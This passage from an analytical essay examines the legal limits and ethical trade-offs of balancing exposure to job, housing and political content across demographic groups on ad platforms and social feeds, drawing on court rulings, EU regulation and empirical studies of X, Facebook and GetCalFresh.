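Disparate impact law gives a platform a reason to correct a skew, but the ban on treating people differently because of race or sex limits how it can do so. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not take such a step unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In 2015 the court upheld disparate impact claims in housing but warned against remedies that use racial targets or quotas. In 2023 it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the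 University of North Carolina.

None of these cases concerned advertising, and no court appears to have decided whether a platform may adjust bids to balance an audience. A system that raised a bid because a particular user was Black would be the hardest to defend. VRS does not do this, because its models do not receive any user's gender or race. But it is still meant to change the racial makeup of an audience, and someone who sees fewer housing ads as a result could object. Since federal agencies now give disparate impact cases low priority, a platform may see more legal risk in correcting a skew than in leaving it alone, although states and private groups can still sue over the skew.

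The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so the ban does not prevent a platform from balancing job ads between men and women, the issue in the Dutch and French decisions against Meta. Balancing by ethnicity is much harder, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive trait has the same protection as the trait itself. An estimate based on surnames would probably count, so choosing a person's ads by estimated ethnicity is likely to be illegal even when the purpose is to correct a skew. The ban would not seem to cover measuring the skew afterward, because measuring it does not show anyone an ad.

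The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data against bias. It originally gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems, which include systems for placing targeted job ads. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They must show that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, restrict reuse of the sensitive data, keep it secure, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

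The amendment extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, which could include news feeds and housing ads. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, written before the final vote, limits the permission to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or cause illegal discrimination. Mondaq reports that European data protection authorities had supported the amendment's general aim but raised concerns about the wider use of sensitive data. The obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

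It is unclear how well this permission fits ad delivery. A company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which suits a model that is tested and repaired once. But every new ad can develop its own skew, so a balancing system has to keep measuring. The permission also does not clearly override the ban on ads based on sensitive data. The safest design in Europe would probably use sensitive data only to measure total exposure and adjust the system as a whole, without using any person's estimated ethnicity to decide which ad that person sees.

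## Should exposure be balanced when people's interests differ?

A platform that can lawfully balance exposure still has to decide whether it should. If women respond to an ad less often than men do, equal exposure overrides a difference in what the two groups seem to want, and the platform needs a reason to do that.

### The case against equal exposure

Suppose men click on ads for fishing gear three times as often as women. To equalize exposure, a platform has to show women more fishing ads or men fewer, so at least one group sees less of what it wants. Nobody has wronged the women who see few fishing ads, so it is hard to say what equal exposure would correct.

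Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, argue that requiring similar treatment for similar people can hurt those the rule aims to protect. Their example is a career fair with three employers and three equally qualified students, each with a different first choice. Under the rule, all three students need the same chance of an interview with each employer, so the university can't send each student to the employer they like best. The loss grows with the number of options. If each user wants only one of ten ads and preferences are evenly split, showing everyone the same mix achieves a tenth of the attainable benefit. A platform under such a rule may also give everyone whatever the majority prefers, which leaves a minority worse off than before.

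Balancing can also reduce the number of people an ad reaches for the same budget, as Imana and colleagues found in tests of Meta's system for balancing ads.

### Do clicks show what people want?

Clicks partly reflect what a platform has shown people before, which weakens the objection about taste, because that objection assumes clicks reveal people's interests. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts afterward, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed.

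The chronological feed shows only accounts that a user follows. In a smaller sample, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. A platform that treated who users follow as evidence of their taste would partly be measuring the effect of its own earlier selection.

Clicks can also reflect impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips and refills it, although the guest hoped the host would take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next item whatever the thoughtful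 side wants.

Suppose an item is worth 1.5 points to the user while she still wants more and nothing afterward, and the time it takes is always worth 1 point. On average she views

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

items, where the first term counts the items she wanted and the second those she viewed on impulse. With *q* = 0.9, she wants ten items on average.

| Probability that an item triggers the impulse (*p*) | Average items viewed | Average net benefit to the user |
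|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 points |
| 50% | 11 | 4 points |
| 80% | 14 | 1 point |
| 90% | 19 | −4 points |

As the content becomes more tempting, the user spends more time on the site and benefits less. In the last row, the user's thoughtful side would be better off never opening the site, so a user who looked highly engaged may suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants to make its users happy. It fails because it can't tell from viewing time alone whether users benefit from the content or just find it tempting.

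Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind on X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 US users about their values, such as caring and tradition, and labeled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. Users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to posts they dislike. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like, which may help explain the gap. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and the data on users' own reactions came from only 149 people.

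These findings make clicks a weaker justification for skewed exposure, but the argument from impulse does little to support equal exposure. If impulse distorts men's and women's clicks in the same way, a better measure of interest would leave the skew in place. The argument from past exposure supports equal exposure better, but only until the platform has shown the ad to both groups long enough to learn whether their interests really differ.

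### What a missed ad costs

Clicks also don't measure how much is at stake. Suppose women click on job ads 2% of the time and on shoe ads 4% of the time, while men click on job ads 6% of the time. A system that maximizes clicks shows women shoe ads. But if a click on a job ad is worth more than twice as much to a woman as a click on a shoe ad, she is better off seeing the job ad. The real ratio is probably far higher, since a job can raise someone's income for years and an irrelevant ad takes only a moment's attention.

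This is a reason to show women more job ads, but not necessarily as many as men see. If an employer can afford only 1,000 impressions, showing them all to men would produce 60 clicks, while showing them all to women would produce 20. Maximizing total benefit would therefore mean favoring men. The case for showing the ads to women has to rest on the fairness principle that a woman who wants the job should have the same chance of hearing about it as a man who wants it.

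Taken literally, that is equality of opportunity, which compares only the people who would click. Equal exposure is a cruder rule, but it doesn't require knowing which women would click.

Most objections to balancing exposure are weak for job ads. A woman who sees an unwanted job ad loses little, and an average difference in taste is no reason to overlook the women who do want the job. The objection about shrinking audiences still holds, because a rule that reduces the total number of job ads shown hurts people who would have applied. That is a reason to guarantee each group a minimum level of exposure as well as limit the difference in exposure between groups.

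For fishing ads, the objections to balancing exposure outweigh the case for it. A woman who misses one loses about as little as if she had missed a shoe ad, so her lower click rate is a good enough reason to show her something else. Past exposure may have shaped her taste here too, but the platform can test this by showing fishing ads to a small random share of women, without balancing exposure for the rest.

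It is harder to decide whether to balance political news. Balance makes the news less relevant to readers, as it does with fishing ads, and many would say that their politics are their own business. Impulse probably distorts clicks more for political news than for job ads, but balance is a poor remedy because a post from the other side may be what provokes an angry reply. The main benefit people hope for, a less divided public, would also go largely to others, so neither a reader's clicks nor her own preferences can measure it.

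### Fairness that takes preferences into account

Kim and colleagues propose a rule that allows differences in treatment if the people affected prefer them. It combines individual fairness with an older idea, envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer what someone else got. Envy-freeness alone would be too strict. If a student with much lower grades envied a top student's interview, the university would have to give both the same chance or cancel the interview.

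Let π(*i*) be the mix of ads that person *i* sees, *D* the difference between two mixes, and *d*(*i*, *j*) the difference between two people for the purpose at hand, such as their qualifications. Preference-informed individual fairness requires that for every pair *i* and *j* there be some alternative mix *p* such that

*D*(*p*, π(*j*)) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*), and *i* likes π(*i*) at least as much as *p*.

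Each person must like their own mix at least as much as some mix close enough to the other person's to count as fair. The university can then give each student at the career fair their first choice, because no student would rather have one of the other interviews.

For advertising, Kim and colleagues apply the first condition to each ad separately. In an example they borrow from Dwork and Ilvento, a tech employer competes with a toy seller for ad space. Ordinary individual fairness requires the platform to show the tech ad to a qualified parent as often as to an equally qualified person without children, even if the parent would rather see the toy ad. Kim and colleagues' condition lets the platform show that parent the toy ad instead, but it still protects a parent who wants the tech job and would otherwise miss the ad because the toy seller bid more.

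Preference-informed parity applies the same idea to groups of users. Suppose all 1,000 men on a site want to see a job ad, as do 700 of the 1,000 women, while the other 300 women prefer something else. If the site shows the ad to everyone who wants it, 100% of the men and 70% of the women see it. Statistical parity forbids this 30-point difference, but preference-informed parity permits it, because showing the ad to all the women would give none of them something she liked better. Preference-informed parity would forbid showing the ad to only 600 of the 700 women who want it, because the other 100 would miss out.

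But the preference-informed individual rule doesn't guarantee that anyone gets what they want. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of men and women, all equally qualified for a job and interested only in seeing its ad. The platform earns 0.6 cents for showing the job ad to anyone, 1 cent for showing a perfume ad to a woman or a tool ad to a man, and nothing for showing perfume to a man or tools to a woman. If it must treat everyone alike, it shows the job ad, because perfume or tools would average only 0.5 cents. Under the preference-informed rule, it can show women perfume and men tools. This satisfies the rule because nobody envies anyone else, even though nobody sees the job ad. Kim and colleagues, who give an abstract version of this example, suggest adding a minimum level of benefit for users.

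To apply the individual rule, a platform also needs to know every user's preferences, including preferences for ads the user has never seen, and how similar any two users are for each kind of ad. With that information, it can find the best allowed mix by solving a linear program. Kim and colleagues prove that the size of the problem grows only polynomially, but their method uses a separate alternative mix for each ordered pair of users, which means about a trillion mixes for a million users.

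The group version needs no measure of similarity, but it still depends on preferences. Kim and colleagues note that a platform could estimate these from behavior but warn that the estimates may be less accurate for minorities. Estimating preferences from behavior also has the same problem as using clicks. A platform that has never shown women a job ad may conclude that they prefer not to see it, and the rule would then allow the skew.

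### Letting users choose

A platform could avoid some of this guesswork by asking users what they want to see. Chawla and colleagues would let users name the categories of ads they care about, and a feed could have sliders for political balance. These controls accommodate differences in taste, but only for people who use them. In the X experiment, 76% of participants began on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Those on the chronological feed were more likely to have a college education (63% versus 56%). An optional setting for job ads might therefore miss many of the people who would benefit most from it.

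A stronger option is to turn off relevance optimization for job, housing and credit ads by default and let users turn it back on. The platform would then stop using predicted clicks to decide who sees these ads, which would remove one cause of skew without requiring data on anyone's gender or race. Other advertisers' bids would still affect who sees the ads, and in the 2021 audit of job ads, most runs were still skewed when Facebook aimed for reach instead of applications. Employers would also pay for more impressions to people who aren't looking for work.

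Corpus and Koenecke point out that people don't choose the gender labels Google infers for them, and that using these labels to correct a skew in exposure gives people even less control over how a platform classifies them. They see a conflict between two harms, because leaving the skew in place means some people hear less about public services. They also recommend that government agencies use offline outreach.

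### What people say they want

Surveys can show whether the public thinks balance is worth the loss in efficiency. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance. In San Diego County, about 23% of people below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the applicants who came through the service's Google ads, and reaching them cost more. The researchers ran separate English and Spanish campaigns to estimate how many applicants the same daily budget could bring in.

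| Share of budget for Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants per day | Spanish-speaking applicants per day | Total | Spanish-speaking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Matching the population below the poverty line would therefore bring in four more Spanish-speaking applicants a day and twelve fewer English-speaking ones. (The paper describes this trade-off as six English speakers for each Spanish speaker, but its daily figures work out to about three.)

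The survey included 1,532 Democrats and Republicans who passed attention and comprehension checks. Koenecke and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five trade-offs, two based on the real campaigns and three hypothetical. Each person compared six ways to spend the budget, two at a time, for 15 choices in total. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the US population.

In the two realistic versions, 73–74% of Democrats and 52–54% of Republicans preferred to give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers. The rest most often chose the option with the most applicants. Each version had only about 150 Republicans, so their margin of error is roughly eight points, and it is uncertain whether most Republicans prefer reaching more Spanish speakers.

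The answers also depended on how the question was posed. When the choice was between helping one Spanish speaker and helping three or six English speakers, most people in both parties chose the larger number. Respondents seem to have cared more about the makeup of the whole group of applicants than about each additional Spanish speaker. The survey was in English and did not specifically recruit people who receive food assistance. GetCalFresh has since moved its spending toward the 23% benchmark.

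A smaller poll had a similar result. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) asked 144 Americans how to distribute free rides to court in an imaginary jurisdiction where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. Only 19% chose the plan that would keep the most people out of jail. The most common choice was to divide the rides according to each group's share of the population, but many people wanted to give Black residents more than their share.

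Both surveys covered important services that were harder to provide to one group, and neither covered whether a platform should show people ads or news that interest them less. They therefore support correcting skew caused by price more strongly than correcting skew caused by taste.

### What balance does to political opinions

The largest test of a more balanced feed took place on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users who agreed to take part. For three months, Facebook gave a lower rank to posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups in half of these users' feeds.

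| Source of posts | Share of an ordinary feed | Share of the changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main measures of political attitudes, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. People saw slightly less uncivil content, and the time they spent on Facebook did not change significantly. They became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained, which partly offset the change.

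The intervention reduced the number of like-minded posts people saw by about 51 a day, but probably few of these were political. Political content makes up about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees. If the same share applied to these posts, people saw only three or four fewer like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues also caution that a three-month intervention can't undo or measure the effects of years on the platform.

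In the X experiment, switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. However, the two results come from different people. Only users who began on the chronological feed could switch the algorithm on, and those users may have been easier to influence. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

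The tone of posts may matter more than which side they come from. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking promoted angrier and more partisan posts than a chronological feed did, and that these posts made readers feel worse about the other side. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed affected hostility between the parties. Adding opposing views can increase polarization. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a US Twitter experiment in which this happened after people saw posts by opinion leaders from the opposing party.

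These results weaken the case for balancing political news as a way to reduce polarization, but they have little bearing on job or housing ads, where the aim is to give people access to opportunities. The best evidence on access here comes from GetCalFresh, which counted applications. By its estimates, moving the whole budget from English to Spanish ads would raise Spanish-speaking applicants from 3 to 13 a day. The tests of Meta's balancing system measured who saw housing ads but did not track whether anyone found a home.
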